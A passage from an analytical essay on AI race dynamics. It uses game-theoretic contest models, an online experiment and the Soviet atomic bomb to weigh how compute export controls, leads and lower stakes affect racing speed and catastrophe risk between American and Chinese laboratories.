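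Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and sets no limit on how fast laboratories develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore leaves each laboratory's reason to race unchanged. It could still reduce risk by making laboratories take more care. But if they all raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

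The six signatories include the main American rivals, so a similar agreement could in principle contain a speed limit. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support, and Gan adds that even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. In Gan's model, the contest would also end if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. But foreign rivals could read those findings too, so a government trying to preserve a national lead would probably not allow it.

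Anthropic hopes that a lead will help talks with China, but the results so far are mixed. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. But days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down wider cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

Anthropic has since taken some steps by itself. It promised to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one, and it delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Amodei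 has proposed a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law for the whole industry. Lifland expects this would postpone full automation by about two months.

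## Why less effort may not mean less danger

A policy could cut total effort and still raise the danger by making one side careless. The contest models can't show this because they measure only how much progress each side makes. That is enough if the problem is wasted money or speed, but a shared catastrophe risk also depends on how carefully each side works. This is the chance of a disaster that would harm every racer, whoever caused it. A waiting period before a laboratory uses a new model, for example, slows progress but also allows more care, because the laboratory has time to test the model.

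In the lottery contest with stakes of 100, doubling the laggard's costs cuts total effort from 50 units to 33, with 22 from the leader and 11 from the laggard. Suppose each unit of careful effort adds the same small amount of danger. If the laggard reacts to its handicap by taking 2.5 times as much risk per unit, total danger returns to its original level. If it takes more risk than that, the handicap increases total danger.

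Whether a laggard would react like that depends on what it could gain from taking risks. Two models of this choice give opposite answers, and one of them supports a wide lead.

### A lead that pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. As in the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues later used for military technology, a team can give up safety to perform better, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works instead of causing a disaster. Unlike in that later model, luck plays no part, so the team with the highest score (its capability minus its safety) always wins.

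The payoffs are also the same, with a team getting 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe win, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by D, and that it has chosen a safety level s. To win, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Undercutting the leader is therefore not worthwhile if:

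s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, but losing also gives it 0.3 (a 60 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5), so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety level of nearly 0.4, for a payoff of nearly 0.4. Losing would give it only 0.35, so it would undercut the leader.

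The chance of disaster in this example is 40 percent. It would be zero with a lead of 0.5 and 90 percent with a lead of 0.05. A wider lead never makes this race more dangerous.

Safety here depends only on the size of the gap, so a subsidy that raises the leader's capability by 0.2 helps as much as a chip control that lowers the laggard's by 0.2. In the lottery contest, the subsidy increases total effort because it makes progress cheaper for the leader, while the chip control reduces total effort. A policy can therefore make a race safer while speeding it up, just as another can make a race more dangerous while slowing it down.

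The relevant gap is between the best team and the second best. If two American laboratories are almost level at the front, pushing a Chinese laboratory further behind them does not widen that gap. Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to bring the front two closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. Raising enmity to 1 while keeping two teams also increases the chance to 67 percent.

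The model favors the leader by assuming that a losing team's recklessness harms nobody. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the laggard has to be ready to race at a safety level of 0.3, or the leader could raise its own safety level without risking defeat. If the loser also built its AI at that level, and both teams otherwise behaved the same, the world would have only an 18 percent chance of escaping disaster. A wider lead would still help, since a lead of 0.4 would raise that chance to 32 percent.

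### A laggard with something to gamble on

The result can reverse if a laggard that rushes has some chance of winning whatever the leader does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a technology that both could deploy before they understand it. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but a version near the limit of what a state knows is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

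Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified version with a single decision shows how a laggard would reason. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and will master the technology in the next period, after which it is certain to win. The laggard is at level 1 and can deploy its best version now. That version wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens, and the laggard loses. Waiting is worth −e, and deploying is worth −d − (1 − w − d)e. The laggard therefore deploys if:

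w × e > d × (1 − e)

The left side is its chance of winning times the loss it would avoid. The right side is the chance of disaster times how much worse a disaster would be than losing.

Suppose rushing gives the laggard a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it rushes, because the expected gain from winning (0.15) is greater than the expected loss from disaster (0.10). With an enmity of 0.3, it waits, because the gain falls to 0.09 and the loss rises to 0.14. If rushing gave it only a 5 percent chance of winning, it would wait at either level of enmity.

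If the laggard catches up to level 2, it no longer has to take such large risks. It can deploy a version as powerful as its old one but better understood, with, for example, a 48 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster. It also has less to fear from waiting, because it may win the race to master the technology. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, assuming that two states at level 2 would both master the technology in the next period and then be equally likely to win.

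| Laggard's position | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | 3% | 3% |
| Behind, with a 30% chance of winning by rushing | 0% | 16.5% |
| Behind, with a 5% chance of winning by rushing | 0% | 0% |

The 16.5 percent includes some danger from the leader. Once the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it deploys its own safer version at once, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A level-2 state could deploy something more powerful and more dangerous, but that option has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster, which isn't worth it in any of these cases.

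Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's level, the laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Safety research can also backfire in the model. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits because rushing is too dangerous. If research halved the chance of disaster to 10 percent and raised the chance of success by the same amount, the laggard would deploy, and the overall chance of disaster would rise from zero to roughly 10 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would deploy even without the research, so the research makes the race safer. A leader that spends its lead on safety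 and shares the results might therefore lead a rival to deploy.

### Why a middling lead may be the worst

Laggards can cut corners on safety in both models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can always stay ahead by giving up a little of its own safety, so in equilibrium the laggard never wins and its recklessness does no damage. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader cannot rule out that a laggard's rushed deployment will succeed, and if the deployment goes wrong, it is a disaster for both sides. The effect of a wider lead therefore depends on whether the laggard can still win, or cause a disaster, by cutting corners.

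A government that widens its lead over a hostile rival may make the race more dangerous before making it safer. A rival that is level with the leader can compete without desperate measures. If it falls some way behind, a gamble may become its best chance. It gives up only when it is so far behind that the gamble would almost certainly fail.

The greater the enmity between the rivals, the larger the lead needed before the laggard stops rushing. If rushing carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 rushes whenever doing so gives it more than a 20 percent chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.8, the threshold falls to 5 percent, and at 0.9 to about 2 percent. Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous in either model.

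This pattern has exceptions. When the slightest lead decides who wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near tie is the most dangerous position because the leader can take almost no safety precautions without falling behind. If rushing helps a distant laggard nearly as much as a close one, a wider lead never makes the laggard give up.

For AI, much depends on how much time a laboratory can save by cutting corners. Lifland's estimate suggests that a Chinese laboratory would gain about two months by ignoring the compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed, far less than an American lead of perhaps seven to nine months. By that measure, a laboratory that rushed would already have almost no chance of catching up. More drastic shortcuts, such as letting AI systems run research almost unsupervised, might save more time.

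But a leader that uses its lead for safety work could narrow the gap to the middle range where racing is dangerous. If American laboratories were eight months ahead and used six of them, a rival could make up the remaining two by skipping precautions. A lasting handicap on the rival would prevent this, but leaky controls may slow it enough to make it desperate while leaving it a chance of winning.

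### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people take more risks when they are behind. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

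Each player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had made unsafe choices. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who won or tied and then suffered the setback lost everything they had earned in the task.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But unsafe play was equally common in the 60 and 90 percent groups, and people who liked risk in a separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

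The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In the regression that supports it most strongly, the coefficient on a player's lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, and each step ahead lowered them by about 26 percent. This estimate applies only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round.

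The result is fragile. That regression adjusts for what each player did in the first round, and without this adjustment the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). The estimate changes sign after a player has chosen the unsafe option and the rival the safe one, so being ahead is then associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression that averages over all these situations also gives a positive coefficient (+0.106), but it too is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

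A rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In the same regression that supports the paper's title, a player who had just chosen safe development and was about level with the rival had 83 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. If AI developers behave the same way, a laggard that cuts corners could prompt the leader to do the same.

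The experiment provides little evidence about a moderate lead. The setback hit only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied. A player who was sure to lose could therefore choose unsafe development in every remaining round and earn more without any risk. In a race where a disaster would harm everyone, a player with no chance of winning still has good reason to hold back, because its own recklessness could ruin it. The gap between players could also grow by no more than half a step per round, so there were few chances to see how people behave when they are very far behind.

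### When a shortage of resources slows safety too

Denying a laboratory chips also takes away chips it could have used for safety research. If a laboratory uses 90 of its 100 units of compute for capability and 10 for safety, and then loses 10 units, it can keep up its pace only by dropping all its safety work.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does.

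If the same resources are split among more firms, the firms together put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This favours policies that leave fewer racers, including compute denial if it drives a rival out of the race.

Cutting every firm's resources while leaving them all in the race has a less certain effect. In the model, it always delays AGI, but its effect on the danger when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Above that level, each firm would expect to lose by achieving AGI and races only because the others do, and cutting resources makes AGI safer. Below it, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for each firm, and cutting resources makes AGI more dangerous.

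In a summary of the research, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that firms with few competitors can use extra resources to improve safety alongside capability. Dziuda suggests in the summary that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of restricting everyone's compute.

The risk at arrival is only part of what matters, because a delay also gives safety knowledge time to build up, as in Gan's model. A shortage of compute could lead each laboratory to do less safety work and still reduce the overall danger, if governments and outside researchers used the extra years well.

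Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result applies to a change in every firm's resources, while export controls restrict only one side's. The controls would work best if a Chinese laboratory dropped out of the race, and worst if it kept racing by cutting its safety budget to cover the added expense. A laboratory that buys smuggled chips and trains its models on rented servers abroad is still racing.

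Even the finding about the number of racers isn't settled. In an earlier model of competition under a shared threat to survival, Polborn (2025) found that adding players reduces recklessness, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, removing a fairly cautious competitor does not restrain the most reckless one.

### Why the prospect of disaster may not deter

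Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a bigger disaster may not slow racers down, because staying out of the race would not protect them from it.

Suppose two racers are each ready to deploy AGI. Deploying costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of going well, in which case the first to deploy gets a prize worth 50 and the other gets nothing. If it goes badly, both lose 200. Going first has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −10. Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −40, because the rival's system also has a 20 percent chance of failing. Each racer would therefore rather go first, even though it expects a loss.

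Doubling the harm from the disaster to 400 changes these values to −50 and −80, but going first is still better by 30. A racer suffers the same harm whoever causes the disaster, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which racers deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 62.5, where deploying becomes worthwhile in its own right. With the worse disaster, it runs from 12.5 to 112.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

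The argument depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If neither racer deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −10, so a racer that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the disaster is severe enough, but thinks it describes the time before a race begins. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk of disaster keeps even firms already in a race from racing forever, provided they can see and respond to each other's progress.

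Tan's example also gives the racers no way to improve their odds when they decide. Where they can choose how careful to be, a worse disaster does make them more careful. Ignoring the cost of deployment, a prize of 50 and a disaster loss of 200 correspond to an enmity of 0.2, which is the prize divided by the sum of the two. Raising the loss to 400 lowers enmity to 0.11. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.1 ahead would then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.9.

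The disaster also stops cancelling out when one racer is safer than the other. A racer that thinks its own system is 10 percentage points less likely to fail than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. That reason is worth 20 in the example and gets stronger as the disaster gets worse. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing this way. If both racers believe they are the safer one, fear of disaster makes both race faster.

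By contrast, a laggard that has to cut corners may do better by letting the leader win. Suppose that rushing would give it only a 40 percent chance of a safe system, compared with the leader's 80 percent. With a prize of 50, rushing is worth −110 to the laggard and letting the leader win is worth −40, so it holds back. Tan warns that a laggard that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. By Tan's own formula, this laggard would do so only if the prize were worth more than 225, which is greater than its loss from the disaster. That requires an enmity of just over 0.5, so here too the danger comes from a hostile laggard with a real chance of winning.

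A wide lead helps in Tan's model, but only if the leader can verify it. A leader that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time no longer has to compare going first with going second. It can give the disaster full weight and wait until deploying is worthwhile in itself, which in the example means waiting until the prize is worth 62.5 instead of 12.5.

Sharing the prize would also remove the suicide region, without anyone falling behind. If the runner-up were guaranteed 44 percent of the prize, neither racer in the example would want to go first until the prize was worth 112.5, the point at which deployment benefits both racers combined. Compute denial could work against such a bargain, because a rival that expects to stay short of chips after the race has little reason to believe a promise to share the winner's gains.

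## When losing is itself a harm

A laggard that has to live with the winner may care as much about preventing its rival's victory as about winning. The calculations of total effort left this motive out. Compute denial reduces the laggard's effort by raising its costs, but if it also makes the laggard more afraid of losing, that fear raises its effort.

### Adding the penalty to the prize

A racer's stake is V + L, where V is the prize and L is the loser penalty. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) use the same sum in *Strategic Nonparticipation* for auctions in which a sale harms the buyers who don't get the item. If two competing firms bid for a patent, each will pay up to its profit from the patent plus the loss it would suffer if its competitor got it.

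Suppose two racers have the same stake, and each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard k. In the all-pay auction:

total spending = (V + L) / k

With a prize of 100 and no penalty for losing, equal racers spend 100 in total, and doubling the laggard's costs cuts this to 50. If denial also leads both racers to expect a penalty of 100 for losing, the stake doubles to 200 and spending returns to 100. Doubling any handicap leaves spending unchanged if the stake also doubles.

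Total effort still falls in this example, from 100 units to 75, because the laggard's money buys less. But the leader averages 50 units, the same as in a level race. In the lottery contest, total effort rises from 50 to 67, so denial would speed the race up.

Denial might make only the laggard more afraid of losing. Suppose the leader's stake is 100 and denial doubles the laggard's costs. The laggard's reach (the most effort it could rationally make) is then 50, and total effort is 37.5. If denial also doubles the laggard's stake to 200, its reach and total effort both return to 100. The race is then as fast as it was before denial, but the racers spend 150 instead of 100 because the laggard pays twice as much for the same progress.

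| Case | Leader's reach | Laggard's reach | Effort, all-pay auction | Effort, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level race | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Laggard's cost doubled | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 33 |
| Same, and laggard's stake up by half | 100 | 75 | 66 | 43 |
| Same, and laggard's stake doubled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Same, and laggard's stake tripled | 100 | 150 | 83 | 60 |
| Same, and both stakes doubled | 200 | 100 | 75 | 67 |

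Reach is the stake divided by the unit cost, so denial discourages the laggard only if it raises the laggard's cost by a larger factor than it raises the stake. If it raises the stake by the larger factor, the laggard becomes the stronger contestant. In the all-pay auction, the leader would then sometimes give up, which is why tripling the laggard's stake produces less total effort than doubling it.

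For a laggard that previously feared no penalty for losing, the break-even penalty is (k − 1) × V. On the rough estimate used earlier, chip controls may multiply a Chinese laboratory's unit cost by about 2.2. If the prize is 100, a new penalty of 120 would cancel the controls' effect. A laggard that already expected a penalty of 100 has a stake of 200, so its penalty would have to rise to 340 to cancel the effect. Denial is therefore less likely to backfire against a rival that was already very afraid of losing.

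The effect of a head start is even more sensitive to fear of losing. In the all-pay auction, a lead of 100 ends the race when both stakes are 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If fear doubles the laggard's stake, total effort rises from zero to 175. The laggard accounts for 150 of that, since it must make up the whole lead to have any chance of winning.

### Why dropping out does not help

Quitting the race would spare the laggard the penalty for losing only if the winner could then no longer harm it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) assumes that buyers cannot "escape to the moon". A country that declines to bid for a missile can still be harmed by whichever country buys it.

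Suppose the prize for winning and the penalty for losing are both 100, and the laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning if it competes. Before subtracting its effort, competing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. Quitting hands victory to the leader, which is worth −100 to the laggard, so the laggard would put in effort worth up to 80 to stay in. Raising the penalty to 200 increases that limit to 120. If quitting instead brought safety, it would be worth 0 and the laggard would quit.

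In the all-pay auction, two equal racers together spend their whole stake, and each can expect to do no better than if it had lost without trying. Both would be better off if nobody won. Jehiel and colleagues find that when buyers fear each other enough, the seller does best by selling to nobody and charging the buyers for not selling. Their example is Ukraine, which received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave up the nuclear missiles it had inherited. No seller can withhold advanced AI from everyone, so the racers would have to agree to stop.

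With more than two racers, the penalty for losing can depend on who wins. When the French food company BSN was competing with Italy's Agnelli group for the mineral-water firm Perrier, BSN proposed that Nestlé acquire Perrier instead, because it feared Nestlé less. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a bidder can sometimes do better by staying out, if its absence lets a less threatening rival win. This option does little for a Chinese laboratory whose main rivals are all American. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2015) finds that the usual results for several racers hold when harms of this kind are small but can fail when they are large.

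### Whether a wide lead raises the stake

The laggard's stake depends on how bad losing would be, so a wide lead does not raise it merely by making the laggard more likely to lose. A wide lead does raise the stake if losing by a wide margin is worse than losing by a narrow one. For example, a country two months behind might match a new weapon before its rival could use it, but might not if it were two years behind.

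*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent by finding and attacking its submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that tried this. A Chinese government that shared the fear would have a very high stake in not losing the race, though the stake would be lower if it agreed with Fearon.

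Denial may also change what the laggard believes about the leader's intentions. A government that sees its rival restrict its chips today may expect worse treatment once the rival has superintelligence. American politicians have encouraged this expectation, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They argue that Washington has not raced consistently either, citing its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The November rule on renting chips abroad may have strengthened Chinese suspicions.

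But the laggard may not believe the lead is decisive. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They also report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A laggard that expects to copy the leader's work cheaply has less to fear from coming second, and may delay spending until there is something to copy.

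These doubts limit how much the stakes rise, but they also make the laggard less likely to be discouraged. A laggard that thinks it can catch up by copying has no reason to think the race is over. Denial discourages a laggard most when it believes both that it cannot catch up and that it could tolerate losing. Advocates who argue that an American lead would settle the future balance of power make the laggard more likely to believe it cannot catch up, but less likely to believe it could tolerate losing.

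### The Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by racing much harder. Radchenko writes in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that Stalin had known about American and British research for years, and that small-scale Soviet work began in 1942. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to lead an all-out effort. Hundreds of geological parties searched for uranium from Siberia to North Korea, and thousands of Gulag prisoners worked in mines and on building sites.

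Cost was hardly an obstacle. In *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov … and Stalin* (1946), Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, recorded Stalin's advice that "one should not look for cheap ways" and that the work should go ahead quickly, in a crude form and on a large scale. Copying also helped, and the notes to the Wilson Center's *USSR Council of Ministers Resolution No. 1286-525ss/op* (1946) describe the first Soviet design as the counterpart of the plutonium bomb that the United States had exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a bomb by August 1949, years before American intelligence expected.

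The stake looks to have risen faster than the costs here, but fear of the American monopoly was only one possible cause of the increased Soviet effort. According to Radchenko, the early effort was small because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany and could not afford to spend heavily on an uncertain project. By late August 1945 that war was over, and Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. Stalin had also put Beria in charge of the project in December 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb.

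Radchenko also argues that Stalin wanted the bomb as a mark of great-power status and was not terrified by it. Stalin told a Polish communist that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. If so, the prize mattered more to him than the penalty for losing. Either way, the stake was high enough that a total monopoly did not discourage him.

The Soviet case applies only partly to AI. Coming second was still very valuable to the Soviet Union, because a country with a few bombs can deter one with many, whereas the contest models give the runner-up nothing. If a second superintelligence would protect its owner as a second country's bombs did, China would have a reason to keep racing even after the United States had won. But China could catch up only before the United States built the first one if that system let its owner stop all others. Nobody has yet demonstrated superintelligence in the way Hiroshima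 demonstrated the bomb, and Stalin could direct labour and materials in a way that a Chinese company answering to shareholders cannot. The nearest parallel would be a Chinese state project that followed a frightening demonstration of what American AI could do.

### A smaller winner's advantage

If a high stake drives the race, lowering the stake should help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, but if that state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, and a loss of control harms each state by C. Leaving disasters aside, the stake is therefore the winner's advantage, W.

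A state will keep to a mutual pause if C is high enough. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formula simplifies to:

C ≥ 5.18 × W × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

A smaller winner's advantage lowers this threshold for both states. A wider gap lowers it for the leader but raises it for the laggard, whose rival is now more likely to win. A mutual pause needs both states, so the laggard's threshold determines whether it can last. The table gives the lowest C at which neither state would break the pause.

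| Position | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because racing improves its odds of winning so much. With a gap of 0.2, it has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and 38 percent if it alone races. It also adds less danger than a state in a level race would, since its recklessness matters only if it wins.

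A wide lead can still reduce the risk of disaster in this model. If W is 1, C is 2 and the states are level, they may both pause, with no risk, or both race, with a 15 percent risk. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. A lead of 0.2 rules out both. The only stable outcome is then that the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the risk is about 6 percent. Reducing W below about 0.66 while keeping the lead would make a mutual pause the only stable outcome.

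Racing costs the states no money in this model, so denial cannot make it too expensive for the laggard, and the result does not test the discouragement effect. The states also choose only once, so neither can punish the other for breaking a pause.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a leader helps the laggard in order to keep it out of the race. Two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, which are useful at once, and any new discovery may be the transformative one that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a harm. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

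Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the pact ends permanently.

Whether the pact can work depends partly on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If their value is below a certain threshold, a large enough gap always allows an outcome in which the laggard does no research, with or without the leader's help. Above that threshold, the gap sometimes has to fall within a range, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. Their sufficient conditions for it are that:

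- discoveries come quickly enough;
- each is valuable, but not too valuable;
- each has a low enough chance of being the transformative one;
- the winner's benefit and the loser's cost add up to enough.

The pact is then stable if the gap lies between a lower limit G′ and an upper limit G″; otherwise both states race. In their worked example, the pact is stable only with a gap of two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader is safe enough that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

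Lowering the penalty for losing can also make the leader unwilling to accept a pact. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty in this example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. Both states then do research because ordinary discoveries are valuable enough here to make it worthwhile.

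Paying the laggard in money is less reliable, because the gap would grow while the laggard stayed out of the race, until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it fell too far behind. Sharing knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the pact. In some cases the pact survives even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

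Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. The parallel is imperfect because some research links receiving civilian nuclear help to a greater likelihood of seeking weapons.

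Compute denial makes such a pact harder if it pushes the gap past the upper limit, since the leader would then have no reason to share. It could also make a pact possible if the rivals had been too close for one. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress correspond to a gap of two discoveries, so a government cannot use the model to predict which effect compute denial would have.

### Lowering the stake or widening the gap

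Halving both racers' stakes reduces total effort exactly as much as a tax that doubles both racers' costs. In the lottery contest, it leaves 25 units of effort, compared with 33 when only the laggard's costs double. In the all-pay auction, it leaves 50, compared with 37.5. Widening the gap therefore works better only if a small lead is decisive, as in the all-pay auction, and the laggard does not become more afraid of losing. If the laggard's stake rises by even a quarter, doubling its costs leaves about 51 units in the all-pay auction, slightly more than halving both stakes does.

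Lowering the stake also slows the leader more than handicapping the laggard does. In the lottery contest, the leader's effort falls from 25 units to 12.5 if both stakes halve, but only to 22 if the laggard's costs double. Lowering the stake also works between close rivals. If three equal laboratories each have half as much to gain from winning, their total effort halves in both models, whereas handicapping one leaves the other two racing each other. In Gan's model, most of the extra risk from racing also disappears once speed no longer affects who gets the prize.

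The two stakes are not equally easy to lower, however. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might make each government less afraid of the other winning, but American companies would still compete for the same customers. Even between governments, removing the loser penalty leaves the prize, so if V and L are both 100, reassurance alone can at most halve the total stake.

A government can also impose chip controls by itself, while reassurance works only if the laggard believes it. The leader might promise to share the benefits of advanced AI or not to use it against the laggard's nuclear forces, but it could break either promise after winning. Reassurance is most believable while the laggard can still retaliate or resume racing, and chip controls reduce its ability to do either.

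Still, the two approaches would reinforce each other if the laggard accepted both. Doubling its costs while halving both stakes would cut total effort to 19 in the all-pay auction and 17 in the lottery contest. Lower enmity would also give the laggard less reason to cut corners on safety. To get these results, the leader would have to convince the laggard that defeat would be tolerable while still withholding the chips it needs to avoid defeat.

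## Sabotage and retaliation by the side that is behind

A laggard that dreads losing and cannot afford to catch up can either quit or spend its money on slowing the leader. In contest theory, sabotage is spending meant to reduce a rival's progress instead of increasing one's own. It includes covert interference and military attack, but also lawful measures such as refusing to sell a rival what it needs.

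### Who attracts sabotage

Sabotage benefits the saboteur most when there are few contestants. Suppose equal racers with stakes of 100 compete in a lottery contest, and one of them can knock out a rival. With two racers, the saboteur's expected gain from the race rises from 25 to 100, because it no longer has to compete. With three, it rises only from 11 to 25, and the other survivor gains just as much without having to sabotage anyone. With four, it rises from 6 to 11. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon for this reason.

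AI can look like a race between many laboratories or between a few countries. If a Chinese laboratory crippled OpenAI, then Google and Anthropic would benefit as much as the attacker. But no third party would take most of the benefit if the Chinese government set back American AI as a whole.

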